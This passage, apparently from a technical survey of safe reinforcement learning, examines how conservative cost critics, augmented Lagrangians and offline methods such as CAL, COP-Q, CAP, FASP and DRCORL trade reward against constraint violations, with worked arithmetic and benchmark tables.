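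The conservative critic cut the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or higher reward. CPO and the ensemble also reached failure rates near zero, but much later. The comparison with the ensemble supports the argument that ensemble disagreement is a poor warning when failures are rare. It isn't conclusive, because the ensemble method was adapted from another algorithm and failure rates don't measure either critic's bias.

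Before training the four-legged robot to walk, Bharadhwaj and colleagues initialized its policy with a controller that could already keep it standing, and they gave the competing methods the same start. They expect their method to fail on tasks where basic stability is hard to achieve, unless the designer makes further assumptions. They suggest training on easier tasks first as one option.

Stricter budgets led to fewer failures but slowed the growth of reward. Even with a budget of zero, the agent failed quite often early on, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute to large errors in the untrained critic. The average failure rate fell below the chosen limits after about 500 episodes, or up to 250,000 steps. An agent that learns only from a failure signal has to fail a few times before it can recognise danger, and a conservative critic can reduce these failures but not eliminate them.

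Their theory also predicts slower learning under a stricter budget, but the direct effect is tiny. The bound on lost reward multiplies the sum of all past values of λ by a factor of at most

(1 − d) + 4√(2δ) · γ/(1 − γ)²

With the same δ and γ as before, the second part is about 5,600, so lowering d from 0.03 to zero hardly changes the factor. A stricter budget more plausibly slows learning by keeping λ high for longer and making the agent reject more actions that would have earned reward.

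## Recovering the reward that caution gives up

When the multiplier λ is updated using an upper confidence bound on cost, the margin kσ reduces the agent's reward by about λ*kσ, where σ is the critics' disagreement. For k = 0.5, σ = 1 and λ* = 2, the agent holds its discounted cost at 2.0 under a budget of 2.5 and gives up about 1 unit of reward. If σ falls to 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.2. These figures assume that the critics' mean estimate is right. If the mean is too low by exactly kσ, the margin only cancels the error and the agent loses no reward.

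A designer can therefore recover reward by getting the critics to agree, or by lowering k when the agent no longer needs such a high value. Agents also lose some reward because they lower their estimates of uncertain rewards, and the link between reward errors and cost errors can reduce that loss.

### A penalty that steepens near the budget

CAL, the algorithm by Wu and colleagues, combines the upper confidence bound with an augmented Lagrangian. Its actor maximises

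Q_r − λ(Q_UCB − d) − (c/2)(Q_UCB − d)²

where Q_UCB is the cautious estimate averaged over a batch and c is a positive constant chosen by the designer, not a cost. The slope of the two penalty terms gives the weight on cost in the actor's update:

effective weight = max(0, λ − c(d − Q_UCB))

With λ = 2, c = 10 and d = 2.5, an estimate of 2.3 gives a weight of 0, and an estimate of 2.6 gives a weight of 3. At exactly 2.5 the weight equals λ, so the extra term does not change the solution.

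The effective weight responds immediately to a change in the estimated cost, but λ moves slowly. Suppose λ rose to 2 while the policy was over budget, and the estimate has since dropped to 2.3. If λ changes by 0.0003 per update, it needs almost 6,700 updates to reach zero. An ordinary Lagrangian actor keeps giving up reward to lower cost until then, whereas CAL's actor already ignores cost when the estimate is 2.3.

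The extra term also makes the policy less sensitive to errors in λ. In the earlier speed example, the reward was 10v, the cost 5v² and the budget 5, and the right λ was 1. If λ is 0.9, an ordinary actor settles at a cost of 6.17, while an actor with the extra term and c = 10 settles at 5.01. However, the term only keeps the estimated cost near the budget, so if the estimate is 1 too low, the true cost will be close to 6 whatever c is.

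To see how the term stops oscillation, suppose that reward and cost both equal the robot's speed and the budget is 1. The actor speeds up whenever λ is below 1 and slows down whenever λ is above 1, so no fixed λ holds it at a speed of 1. Without the term, if speed and λ each follow their own gradient at the same rate, they circle the solution forever. Setting c = 2 stops the oscillation. Setting c = 10 does too, but an error in λ then takes nearly five times as long to shrink by 63%.

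Wu and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied c. Larger values reduced oscillation but slowed reward growth, and very large values penalised any step over the cautious boundary so heavily that the agent was slow to use more of its budget. They set c to 10 for most tasks, 100 for the ant, and 1,000 for the half-cheetah and the humanoid. At c = 1,000 and λ = 2, the weight falls to zero once the estimate is 0.002 below budget, and an error of 0.01 in the batch average changes the weight by 10. The right value of c therefore depends on the scale of the costs and on how noisy the estimates are.

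### Do the critics come to agree?

Wu and colleagues argue that stability removes the margin indirectly. A policy that oscillates less collects most of its data near one solution, so the critics train on many examples of the same states and actions. Their estimates converge and σ shrinks. The margin kσ shrinks with it, which lets the agent move closer to its true budget.

They prove only the first step. They define an "energy", the sum of the squared speeds at which the policy and λ change, and show that it falls steadily near a locally optimal policy if c is large enough. The proof treats training as continuous and assumes that the budget binds at the optimum, with λ above zero. It also takes the cost estimate as a given function of the policy, so it does not establish whether the critics agree or whether their estimates are correct. Low energy means that the policy has nearly stopped changing,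 which can also happen at a poor policy.

The evidence for the later steps comes from the hopping robot and PointButton2. As CAL trained, its critics' disagreement fell towards zero, and the cautious estimate approached the cost measured in test runs. The cost of training episodes became less variable and moved closer to the limit. Some of this would probably happen without the augmented term, since critics tend to agree more as data accumulate. But versions that used only the upper confidence bound oscillated much more, within a training run and between runs.

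The same mechanism can trap an agent. Wu and colleagues describe the region around each local optimum as absorbing, and data gathered there do little to resolve the critics' disagreement elsewhere. Suppose the robot has settled on a route worth 10 when another route within budget is worth 12. If the critics disagree about the second route's cost, its margin stays large because the robot never takes that route. ORAC, the method in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately collects data where the critics disagree, which can shrink the margin on such a route. This kind of exploration can be combined with the augmented Lagrangian, which Li and colleagues use in their versions of both ORAC and COX-Q.

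### CAL on the benchmarks

Wu and colleagues compared CAL with three off-policy methods: SAC with PID control of λ, WCSAC, and CVPO, which trains the actor through an intermediate policy instead of alternating directly between updates to the actor and λ. With little data, CAL clearly outperformed all three on every task. WCSAC was at a disadvantage because its setting of α = 0.1 gave it a stricter goal than keeping the average cost within budget.

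The CAL experiments also included five on-policy methods, each trained for 5 million steps. On every task, CAL's reward was comparable to the highest final reward among them, and CAL reached it in far fewer steps. IPO earned more than CAL on several navigation tasks but much less on the speed-limit tasks. None of the five on-policy methods stayed within the budget on every task. These results show that CAL is a strong method overall, but they don't show how much of the reward lost to its own safety margin it recovered. Measuring that would require comparing CAL with the upper confidence bound alone at the same true cost.

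Later tests by other researchers were less favourable. In *COP-Q*, Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026) ran CAL on four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10 per 400-step episode. CAL ended up using almost none of the allowed cost and earning much less reward than their own method. They made one update per environment step, whereas Wu and colleagues made 20 on most tasks, and this may have affected how far the critics converged.

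A margin can also use up most or all of a small budget. With γ = 0.975, the value Li and colleagues used for navigation, a budget of 10 per episode converts to a discounted budget of 1.0. If k = 0.5 and the critics disagree by 2, the margin is 1.0, the entire budget.

### The advertising trial

Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a real advertising platform that bids for slots on behalf of advertisers. Each advertiser sets a target return on investment and a maximum total payment. The platform bases its initial bid on the predicted chance of a click, the chance of a purchase and the purchase's value, and the agent multiplies this bid by a number between 0.5 and 1.5. The agent's reward is the advertiser's payment, and the constraint is that the return must reach the target.

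The trial lasted four weeks and produced 204.8 million bidding records from 47,244 advertisers. The policy could change only once a week. Each advertiser switched between policies trained by the different methods, so that differences between advertisers would not distort the comparison. The table shows normalised payments in thousands and the rate at which returns missed their targets.

| Method | Payments, week 3 | Violations, week 3 | Payments, week 4 | Violations, week 4 |
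|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCSAC | 0 | 22.57% | 25.61 | 22.70% |
| CVPO | 25.20 | 21.38% | 51.06 | 20.52% |
| CUP | 59.47 | 20.88% | 95.80 | 19.50% |
| SAC with PID control | 29.71 | 23.12% | 58.22 | 23.07% |
| CAL | 208.65 | 18.15% | 226.37 | 17.26% |

CAL had the highest payments and the fewest violations in both weeks, so its higher reward did not come from missing more targets. Its violation rate was still 17 to 18%, which would be far too high if the targets were firm limits. WCSAC's payment of zero probably reflects the normalisation, since a policy that made no payments would be unlikely to have a violation rate of 22.57%. If the platform subtracted a baseline, the differences between the methods' payments are meaningful, but the ratios are not.

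CAL's payments were 656.31 in the first week and 372.51 in the second, well above the later figures. A shrinking margin should raise payments over time, all else being equal. But demand for advertising can change from week to week, so the fall doesn't show that the margin grew.

The trial also provides little evidence about cost critics in particular. Its cost is the negative of the advertiser's revenue, so the constraint starts violated and the agent can satisfy it only as revenue comes in. Wu and colleagues also used a ratio of the two critics' estimates in place of the usual comparison of cost with budget, so an error in either critic affects the constraint.

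### Using the link between reward and cost errors

Many agents use cautious estimates of reward as well as cost, usually by taking the smaller of two reward estimates. This lowers the estimated reward of the actions for which the critics' estimates are most uncertain, including some that are both safe and rewarding.

COP-Q adjusts this penalty according to the correlation ρ between the critics' reward and cost estimates. It trains three critics that each predict both quantities, then calculates the means μ_r and μ_c, the standard deviations σ_r and σ_c, and ρ. A Cholesky factorisation, which is a kind of square root for a covariance matrix, turns these numbers into one cautious pair of estimates. For an agent with a cost budget, the formula works out as

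cost estimate = μ_c + β · σ_c · λ/√(1 + λ²)

reward estimate = μ_r − β · σ_r · (√(1 − ρ²) − λρ)/√(1 + λ²)

where β sets the overall level of caution. The cost estimate does not depend on ρ, so the correlation can reduce caution about reward without reducing caution about cost. This is what Li, Zanger and colleagues mean by putting safety first.

The factor λ/√(1 + λ²) also appeared in the earlier calculation of how selection lowers cost estimates, where the agent chose among five equally good actions. The table extends that calculation to correlated errors, assuming λ = 1, β = 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for both reward and cost errors.

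| Correlation ρ | COP-Q's reward penalty | Reward overestimate from selection |
|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| −0.6 | 0.99 | 1.04 |

When the correlation is positive, an action whose reward looks too high tends to have a cost that also looks too high, so the actor is less likely to choose it and a smaller penalty is enough. COP-Q adjusts the penalty in the right direction, though too far at +0.6. The fixed cost margin of 0.71 fits less well. At λ = 1, selection lowers the cost estimate by the same amounts as it raises the reward estimate, so the margin is larger than necessary at +0.6 and too small at −0.6.

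With a high λ, the penalty can become a bonus. At λ = 3 and ρ = 0.6, COP-Q raises the reward estimate by 0.32. This is again the right direction in the five-action example, because selection then lowers the estimate by 0.37.

Anyone implementing COP-Q should check the sign of ρ. Li, Zanger and colleagues say the method helps most when reward and safety are negatively correlated. In the formula above, the penalty shrinks when reward and cost are positively correlated. These statements agree if "safety" means the opposite of cost, but they don't give the sign convention for the correlations they measured in tasks with a budget. For the humanoid with a speed limit, they report a correlation of −0.39. At λ = 1, this gives a reward penalty of 0.38 under one convention and 0.93 under the other.

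### What COP-Q achieved

Li, Zanger and colleagues first tested COP-Q on four walking robots, in tasks that had no cost budget and ended the episode when the robot fell. They treated staying upright and moving forward as the safety objective, and saving energy as the reward. They compared COP-Q with three versions of SAC. The first used a separate pair of critics for each objective, the second took the lower estimate of each objective from two shared critics, and the third used the shared critic with the lower total. The table gives the average number of falls in 1,000 test episodes.

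| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate critics | 16 | 19 | 22 | 912 |
| Lower estimate of each objective | 19 | 88 | 21 | 970 |
| Critic with the lower total | 253 | 62 | 31 | 968 |
| COP-Q | 7 | 13 | 23 | 31 |

The humanoid fell in more than 90% of episodes under every method except COP-Q, probably because the other agents had not yet learned to walk. The difference therefore more likely comes from learning speed than from caution near a limit. COP-Q made no difference for the ant.

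The tests with a cost budget are more relevant here. On the speed-limit tasks, SAC-Lagrangian with a single cost critic exceeded the cost limit for the hopper, walker2d and ant. Adding an upper confidence bound, or using CAL, made the policies safer but made reward grow more slowly, especially for the hopper and the humanoid. COP-Q kept its cost below or close to the limit and earned more reward. In navigation, it also earned much more reward than CAL and had rewards similar to ORAC's on three of four tasks, without special exploration or quantile critics. The results are presented as curves, from ten seeds for the walking robots and six for navigation.

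It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from the correlation. The measured correlations in navigation ranged from −0.09 to −0.25, with β set to 0.5. Even under the favourable sign convention, the strongest correlation lowers the reward penalty only from 0.35 to 0.25 standard deviations at λ = 1. The effect could still be noticeable because COP-Q applies the penalty in its targets, where it accumulates.

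COP-Q's cost margin is also smaller than CAL's when λ is low. At λ = 0.2 and β = 0.5, it is 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.5 in CAL, although COP-Q adds the margin to the targets as well. Running COP-Q with the correlation fixed at zero would separate these effects, but Li, Zanger and colleagues did not report this test.

### When the correlation is unreliable

COP-Q becomes unstable when the covariance matrix is nearly singular. This happens when the reward and cost estimates are almost perfectly correlated, or when the critics' estimates vary far more for one than for the other. Li, Zanger and colleagues show that COP-Q can multiply an error in the covariance by at most the square root of the ratio between the matrix's largest and smallest eigenvalues. For equal standard deviations, this bound is 2 at a correlation of 0.6 and about 10 at 0.98. If one standard deviation is 100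 times the other, the bound is at least 100, so a 1% error in the covariance could become as large as the correct answer.

Li, Zanger and colleagues demonstrated the problem by giving the walking robots a safety signal of 1 for staying upright and 0 for falling. The critics' safety estimates then hardly differed. COP-Q was no safer than SAC with separate critics, and its training was particularly unstable for the hopper and the humanoid. The fall counts in the table thus depend partly on the inclusion of forward speed in the safety signal, which they chose partly to avoid this problem.

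A correlation calculated from three critics is also very noisy. If the true correlation is zero and the errors are normal, the calculated value lies outside ±0.71 half the time. At λ = 1 and β = 1, a value of +0.71 removes the reward penalty, and −0.71 raises it to 1.0. The actor may then favour actions whose penalty is low by chance, which is another form of selection. More critics would make the correlation steadier but require more computation.

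### Changing the amount of caution during training

The best value of k can change as an agent learns. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) supports this indirectly. It tests an algorithm that penalises both reward and cost for uncertainty in a learned model of the environment. Weaker penalties led to better performance, and stronger ones made the agent keep to its constraint more reliably. A designer could start with a strong penalty and weaken it on a fixed schedule.

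A fixed schedule needs no feedback, but it lowers k whether or not the critics have improved. If k falls from 2 to 0.5 while σ falls from 1 to 0.2, the margin falls from 2.0 to 0.1. If σ stays at 1 because the robot keeps entering new places, the margin still falls to 0.5. MICE's fading factor has the same weakness. Keeping k constant is safer in this respect, since the margin then shrinks only when the critics agree more closely.

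Feedback from measured cost can set k instead:

k ← max(0, k + η_k(measured cost − d))

Suppose λ is updated using the cautious estimate and k using the measured cost. Then λ stops changing when the cautious estimate equals the budget, and k stops changing when the true cost equals the budget. Both can hold only if kσ exactly cancels the bias. In the speed example, with a bias of −1 and σ = 0.5, k settles at 2, and the robot earns the full reward of 10 at a cost of 5. If λ is also updated using the measured cost, kσ may not cancel the bias, because λ and k both stop changing as soon as the cost meets the budget, whatever their values.

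The rule has limits even in the first case. If the critics overestimate cost by 1, k would have to be −2, but it can't go below zero. If they all underestimate it by 1 and σ falls to 0.05, k has to rise to 20, and any state where the critics disagree then gets a very large margin.

### Feedback control in CAP

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) tested this kind of feedback in an algorithm called CAP, which learns a model of the environment and plans its actions with it. CAP adds a penalty κu to each predicted cost, where u measures the model's uncertainty. After each episode, it changes κ in proportion to the measured cost minus the limit.

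They also derived a fixed penalty that guarantees safety with high probability, but found it too cautious to use. In a small world with 64 states and four actions, where each step has a cost of 0 or 1, the penalty is about 0.89 per step before scaling, after 100 tries of an action and at 95% confidence. Penalties this large may leave no policy that meets the limit.

In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, CAP came close to the best possible reward and never exceeded the limit during training. Fixed values of κ between 0.01 and 0.1 led to lower rewards and more violations. The values CAP set differed widely between worlds, which explains why no single value suited them all.

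On a half-cheetah with a speed limit, CAP reached a reward of 1,456 and a cost of 144 against a limit of 152 after 100,000 steps. It exceeded the limit in an average of 1.7 of its 100 episodes. PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier took a million steps to reach a similar reward of 1,437, at a cost of 151, and had 108 violations. Much of CAP's speed comes from planning with a model, so the comparison with fixed values of κ is better evidence for the feedback itself. With low fixed values the agent exceeded the limit, and with κ = 10 it did not learn to earn reward.

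Feedback of this kind can't reduce caution if the limit is zero. In a car-racing task, Ma and colleagues counted every skid as a cost and allowed none. The measured cost can never be below zero, so κ could only rise or stay the same. Li and colleagues had a similar problem in their driving experiment, where the limit was 0.01. COX-Q normally reduces exploration when recent costs exceed the limit. The driving policy exceeded it throughout training, so this rule would have ended exploration, and they switched it off.

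### Other kinds of feedback

Some methods track whether an episode went over budget but not by how much. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) raises a multiplier by 0.01 after an episode that violates its constraint and lowers it by 0.01 after any other, so the multiplier is steady when half the episodes are over budget. In the earlier example where one episode in 20 goes far over budget, the multiplier falls 19 times for every rise and ends at zero, even though the average cost is too high. To aim for violations in 5% of episodes, a designer could make each rise 19 times as large as each fall.

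An agent can also vary its caution within a single training run or episode. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that using one multiplier for several episodes penalises the agent too heavily in episodes that already meet the budget. Its policy takes the cost expected over the rest of the episode as an input, so the same network can act differently depending on that cost. The policy therefore needs a value for the remaining cost at every step.

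*DiffCVaR* (2026) adjusts how much risk a robot accepts as it moves among obstacles, because a fixed risk level can make the robot too cautious in crowded, fast-changing surroundings. The method filters the robot's actions rather than correcting a cost critic. It uses predictions of how obstacles may move instead of measured costs, so it can react before anything goes wrong, but how well it reacts depends on the quality of those predictions.

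### Fewer updates per step

The number of updates per environment step can also affect how cautious an agent is. Li and colleagues reduced it to one for CAL because more updates quickly made the agent over-cautious when the cost was either 0 or 1 and rarely 1. They contrast these tasks with Wu and colleagues' speed-limit tasks, where the cost is the robot's speed and the critic gets a useful signal at nearly every step. They don't give figures for CAL at the two settings.

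One likely reason is that CAL also adjusts λ at every update. With a learning rate of 0.0003, a persistent excess over the budget can raise λ by about 0.3 in 1,000 environment steps with one update per step, and by about 6 with 20 updates per step. If costs are rare, the robot may have met only a few hazards by then. The faster rise in λ could outweigh the extra underestimation that frequent critic updates tend to cause.

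A designer could test this explanation by updating the critics 20 times per step but λ only once. In the navigation tests by Li, Zanger and colleagues, CAL still left almost its entire budget unused even with all updates reduced to one per step.

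## Correcting cost estimates when no new data can be collected

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset, such as recordings of people steering the robot around hazards, and does not act until training is over. It therefore cannot correct its cost estimates by trying actions and observing what happens. New data would usually correct underestimates sooner than overestimates, because the agent avoids actions whose costs it overestimates. Without new data, the actor still favours actions whose costs are underestimated, and more training will not remove errors that come from gaps in the dataset.

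AEC, MICE and CAP all adjust their corrections using measured costs, which an offline agent doesn't have, so the designer has to set the amount of caution in advance.

### Treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

Xu, Zhan and Zhu proposed Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ) for this setting in 2022. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, describe its two main parts. CPQ assigns high costs to unfamiliar actions as well as unsafe ones, and it updates the reward critic only with actions whose estimated cost is safe. A program can do the second by changing the reward target to

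y_r = r + γ · Q_r(s′, a′) if Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ d, and y_r = r otherwise

An action that leads to apparent danger then loses all its later reward.

The objection to this approach is that it distorts the cost of familiar actions too. Suppose the policy chooses an unfamiliar action 20% of the time in every state, and training holds the estimates of those actions 5 above their true cost. The targets for familiar actions include these inflated estimates, so familiar actions end up too high by x, where

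x = γ(0.8x + 0.2 × 5), which gives x = 4.76

A familiar action with a true cost of 2.0 now has an estimated cost of 6.76, which exceeds the discounted budget of 2.5. If every action's estimated cost exceeds the budget, the reward critic can no longer learn from later rewards.

Published tests of CPQ mostly use DSRL, a collection of recorded datasets for safe offline learning. DSRL scales results so that a reward of 1 is about the best in the data and a cost of 1 is the limit. On a four-legged robot with a speed limit, CPQ earned a reward of −1.01, well below the worst recorded run. CPQ's caution may not be the only cause of this low reward, since a method that lacks its reward rule scored the same.

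### Holding dangerous actions above a threshold

Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, raise the estimates of selected actions only. Their method, FASP, first gives each recorded action a score for how soon a cost follows:

F(s, a) = E[ max over t < H of 0.95^t · c_t ]

If costs are 0 or 1 and the first one comes after t steps, the score is 0.95^t. FASP labels an action unsafe if its score is above 0.5, which means that a cost follows within 14 steps. Training then continues as follows:

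1. A generative network learns to produce state-action pairs like those in the data, given a score and the cost remaining in the episode.
2. A classifier picks out the generated pairs that look unsafe.
3. The program asks the generator for scores and costs outside the recorded range. It keeps the resulting pairs that the network reconstructs poorly, and treats them as unfamiliar.
4. The cost critic learns from the recorded data while keeping its average estimate for the unsafe and unfamiliar pairs at or above a threshold q.

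The last step solves

minimise E[ (Q_c(s, a) − y)² ] subject to E_generated[ Q_c(s, a) ] ≥ q

with a multiplier λ_c of its own. If the critic were a table, each estimate would become

Q_c(s, a) = y + (λ_c/2) · g(s, a)/μ(s, a)

where g and μ are the pair's shares of the generated and the recorded data.

Tao and colleagues prove that the estimate for every unsafe pair reaches q if λ_c is large enough for the worst pair. In training, however, λ_c stops rising once the average estimate reaches q. If q is 2.5, it could stop rising when half the unsafe pairs have an estimate of 5 and the other half have an estimate of zero. The formula also divides by the pair's share of the recorded data, which is zero for a pair that is absent from the data, so the proof does not cover the pairs that most need a correction.

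FASP also keeps the reward estimates of these pairs below a limit. The formula for this limit gives a reward per step, but the critic estimates a discounted total. With rewards between 0 and 1 and danger 14 steps away, the formula gives −0.15. At γ = 0.99, an implementation would have to multiply this by 1/(1 − γ) = 100 and keep the critic's estimate below about −15.

On nine DSRL tasks, FASP had an average reward of 0.72 and an average cost of 0.08, and it stayed within the cost limit on every task. CPQ had an average reward of 0.16 and an average cost of 2.70. A method based on the transformer, a type of sequence model, earned a slightly higher average reward than FASP, 0.74, but its average cost was 1.11. On seven of the tasks, FASP earned the most reward of any method that stayed within the limit. On the task where a four-legged robot must obey a speed limit, imitating the safe recordings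 earned more reward than FASP, 0.98 compared with 0.83, but had a cost of 0.29, while FASP's cost was zero.

An average cost of 0.08 leaves most of the budget unused. Tao and colleagues also varied the score above which FASP labels an action unsafe. The table gives the reward for each task, with the cost in brackets.

| Score threshold | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
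| Steps of warning | 1 | 6 | 14 | 24 | 45 |
| CarCircle | 1.03 (2.40) | 1.00 (0.89) | 0.67 (0.02) | 0.62 (0.00) | 0.53 (0.00) |
| PointGoal2 | 0.97 (4.50) | 0.83 (1.13) | 0.86 (0.46) | 0.31 (0.13) | 0.29 (0.03) |
| Ant, speed | 1.21 (2.66) | 0.89 (1.22) | 0.83 (0.07) | 0.41 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) |

The paper gives 32 steps for the last column, but 0.95^t only falls below 0.10 after 45.

On CarCircle, the default threshold of 0.50 earned a third less reward than a threshold of 0.75, which stayed within the limit. On the other two tasks, 0.75 exceeded the limit. Tao and colleagues learned this by running the trained policies, which a designer with only a dataset can't do.

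The experiments don't isolate the cost correction. To test the part that detects unfamiliar pairs, Tao and colleagues trained on less data instead of removing that part. With a quarter of the driving simulator data, FASP stayed within the limit, while a policy that imitated safe recordings exceeded it. They did not measure the cost critic's bias.

### Letting an upper bound choose the update

Guo and colleagues combine three kinds of caution in a method called DRCORL. A diffusion model (a generative network that turns noise into samples) learns to imitate the policy that collected the data, and training penalises the new policy for departing from it. The cost critics minimise

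E[ (Q_c(s, a) − y)² ] − α · E_policy[ Q_c(s, a) ]

which raises the estimates of actions the policy would choose. Finally, the program compares the budget with an upper confidence bound, using four critics and k = 2.

The second term resembles the conservative term of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, but theirs also lowers the estimates for recorded actions. Because the second term here doesn't, it still raises the estimates when the policy matches the data. If the estimates are stored in a table, each target would rise by α/2 on average. At γ = 0.99, an α of 0.05 would then add 2.5 to the discounted estimate, as much as the whole budget in the running example.

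DRCORL has no multiplier in its main version. The program converts the upper bound into a cost per episode by multiplying it by (1 − γ) and the episode length, and then chooses one of three updates. With a limit of 10 per episode and the initial tolerance of 20%, the rule is:

| Upper bound per episode | Update |
|---|---|
| Below 8 | Raise reward only |
| 8 to 12 | Combine both aims |
| Above 12 | Lower cost only |

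If the critics' mean is 7 and their standard deviation is 1, the bound is 9 and the program combines both aims. With the same mean, a standard deviation of 3 raises the bound to 13, and the program ignores reward. The tolerance shrinks to zero during training.

The program averages two directions, one that raises reward and one that lowers cost. If they conflict, it first removes from each the part that opposes the other. Suppose each unit of speed adds one unit to both reward and cost, while each unit of turning adds one unit to cost alone. The reward direction is then one unit faster, and the cost direction is one unit slower with one unit less turning. The combined update is 0.25 units faster with 0.75 units less turning, which increases reward by 0.25 and reduces cost by 0.5. Because the update depends on the cost critic's slopes, an error that varies between actions can still point it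 in the wrong direction.

Staying close to the recorded policy is no safeguard if that policy was unsafe. In Guo and colleagues' tests, plain imitation had costs of 4 to 19 times the limit. They prove that the new policy's discounted cost exceeds the recorded policy's by at most

(c_max + γε) · √(2δ)/(1 − γ)²

where c_max is the highest cost per step, δ measures the distance between the policies, and ε is the largest average cost advantage of the recorded policy's actions over the new policy's. With c_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is more than the highest possible discounted cost unless δ is below 0.00005.

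DRCORL was the only method within the limit on all four speed-limit tasks. The next table shows DRCORL's and FASP's results on the tasks they share, along with the CPQ results from each paper.

| Task | DRCORL | CPQ beside DRCORL | FASP | CPQ beside FASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.88 (0.89) | −1.01 (0.00) | 0.83 (0.00) | −1.02 (0.90) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.86 (0.00) | 0.71 (14.7) | 0.98 (0.17) | 0.29 (0.71) |
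| Hopper | 0.68 (0.79) | 0.57 (0.00) | 0.81 (0.20) | 0.39 (15.31) |
| Walker2d | 0.74 (0.30) | 0.08 (0.96) | not tested | not tested |

In one set of results, CPQ stays within the cost limit on the hopper and far exceeds it on the half-cheetah, while the other set shows the reverse. Different cost limits or training settings could explain this contradiction. The table is therefore poor evidence on whether FASP or DRCORL is better, but it does show that raising the cost of unfamiliar actions doesn't reliably keep an agent within its limit.

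On Walker2d, two of the other methods earned slightly more reward than DRCORL while staying within the cost limit. DRCORL also stayed within limits of 20 and 30. However, Guo and colleagues did not vary k or test DRCORL without its upper bound, so its safety may come mainly from the other two kinds of caution.

### Caution in a frozen agent

An agent can also learn in a simulator and then act with its weights frozen. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* adds a safety check, Q-Barrier, to one such agent, SCARED. SCARED adapts to a new task only by taking its history of rewards and costs as input.

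In tasks with continuous actions, the check samples eight actions from the policy. For each one, it takes the highest estimate of four cost critics, Q⁺, and compares it with B, the part of the episode's budget that is left. The agent then picks an action with a probability proportional to

exp( −max(0, Q⁺(s, a) − B) )

If B is 2.5 and three actions have estimates of 2.0, 3.5 and 5.5, their probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 4%. In practice, the program first multiplies B by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the task, which removes some of the caution added by taking the maximum. With a factor of 1.25, the probabilities become 56%, 39% and 5%.

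Unlike an offline learner, this agent still observes the costs it incurs. These observations don't correct an underestimate in the critics, but each cost reduces B and makes later checks stricter.

The paper compared SCARED with and without Q-Barrier on five tasks over a range of budgets. The first two columns show the change in return and cost.

| Task | Return | Cost | Next-state error | Resulting cost error | No action passes |
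|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | +54% | −44% | 0.003 | 0.36 | not reported |
| Point robot | +36% | −2% | 0.008 | 0.08 | 0.1% |
| Car | +10% | −1% | 0.009 | 0.10 | 0.4% |
| Ant | +31% | −74% | 0.005 | 0.05 | 2.6% |
| HalfCheetah | −39% | −81% | 0.046 | 0.04 | 20.7% |

The half-cheetah had the largest prediction error and the most conservative behaviour. The paper offers the error as a plausible explanation for the behaviour, but the evidence for this link is weak. The error is in a learned model's prediction of the robot's next internal state, which the safety check doesn't use. The resulting error in the cost estimate was the smallest of the five tasks, although cost scales may differ between tasks.

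The last column shows a more direct reason. In about a fifth of the half-cheetah's decisions with budget left, none of the eight sampled actions passed the check, and sampling 16 didn't help. The critics may have overestimated cost in these states. Budgets were spread evenly from 0 to 5, and SCARED's average cost was only 1.84 even without the check, compared with 0.35 with it. But the critics did not overestimate cost everywhere, since the highest estimate was below its own one-step target on about 30% of the half-cheetah's steps. This was the largest share for any task.

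In the grid world, using four critics instead of one raised the return from 0.77 to 0.90 and lowered the cost from 1.24 to 0.92. Even with a single critic, the method did better than SCARED alone, so most of the gain in return came from other parts of the method.

The frozen agent did not stay reliable for long, even though it observed costs. Its training histories for the point robot covered about 20 episodes. Between episodes 20 and 100, the robot's cost per episode rose from 1.7 to 11.5 and its return fell by almost half.

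### Was the amount of caution tested?

In all three newer methods, some settings that control caution have experimental support and others rest on assumption.

| Method | Tested by running policies | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| FASP | Score threshold, on three tasks | Cost threshold q |
| DRCORL | Strength of the pull towards recorded behaviour | k = 2 and the weight α |
| Q-Barrier | Number of critics and strength of the penalty, in the grid world | Budget factors of 1.25 and 1.5 |

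The tests required new episodes, so a designer who cannot collect any can use the results only if the new task resembles the tested ones. The FASP results suggest that this is risky to assume, because the score threshold that worked best on CarCircle led to violations of the limit on both other tasks.

A designer can set aside some recordings and compare their costs with a critic's estimates, but this only tests estimates for the policy that made the recordings. To test a new policy, the designer would have to give more weight to episodes that the new policy is more likely to produce. If it is 10% more likely to choose each recorded action, an episode of 100 steps gets a weight of 1.1^100, or about 13,800. A few episodes then determine the result, and dangers missing from the recordings don't affect it. Guo and colleagues suggest relaxing the offline setting where possible, by checking costs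 in a simulator or collecting a few episodes with the new policy.
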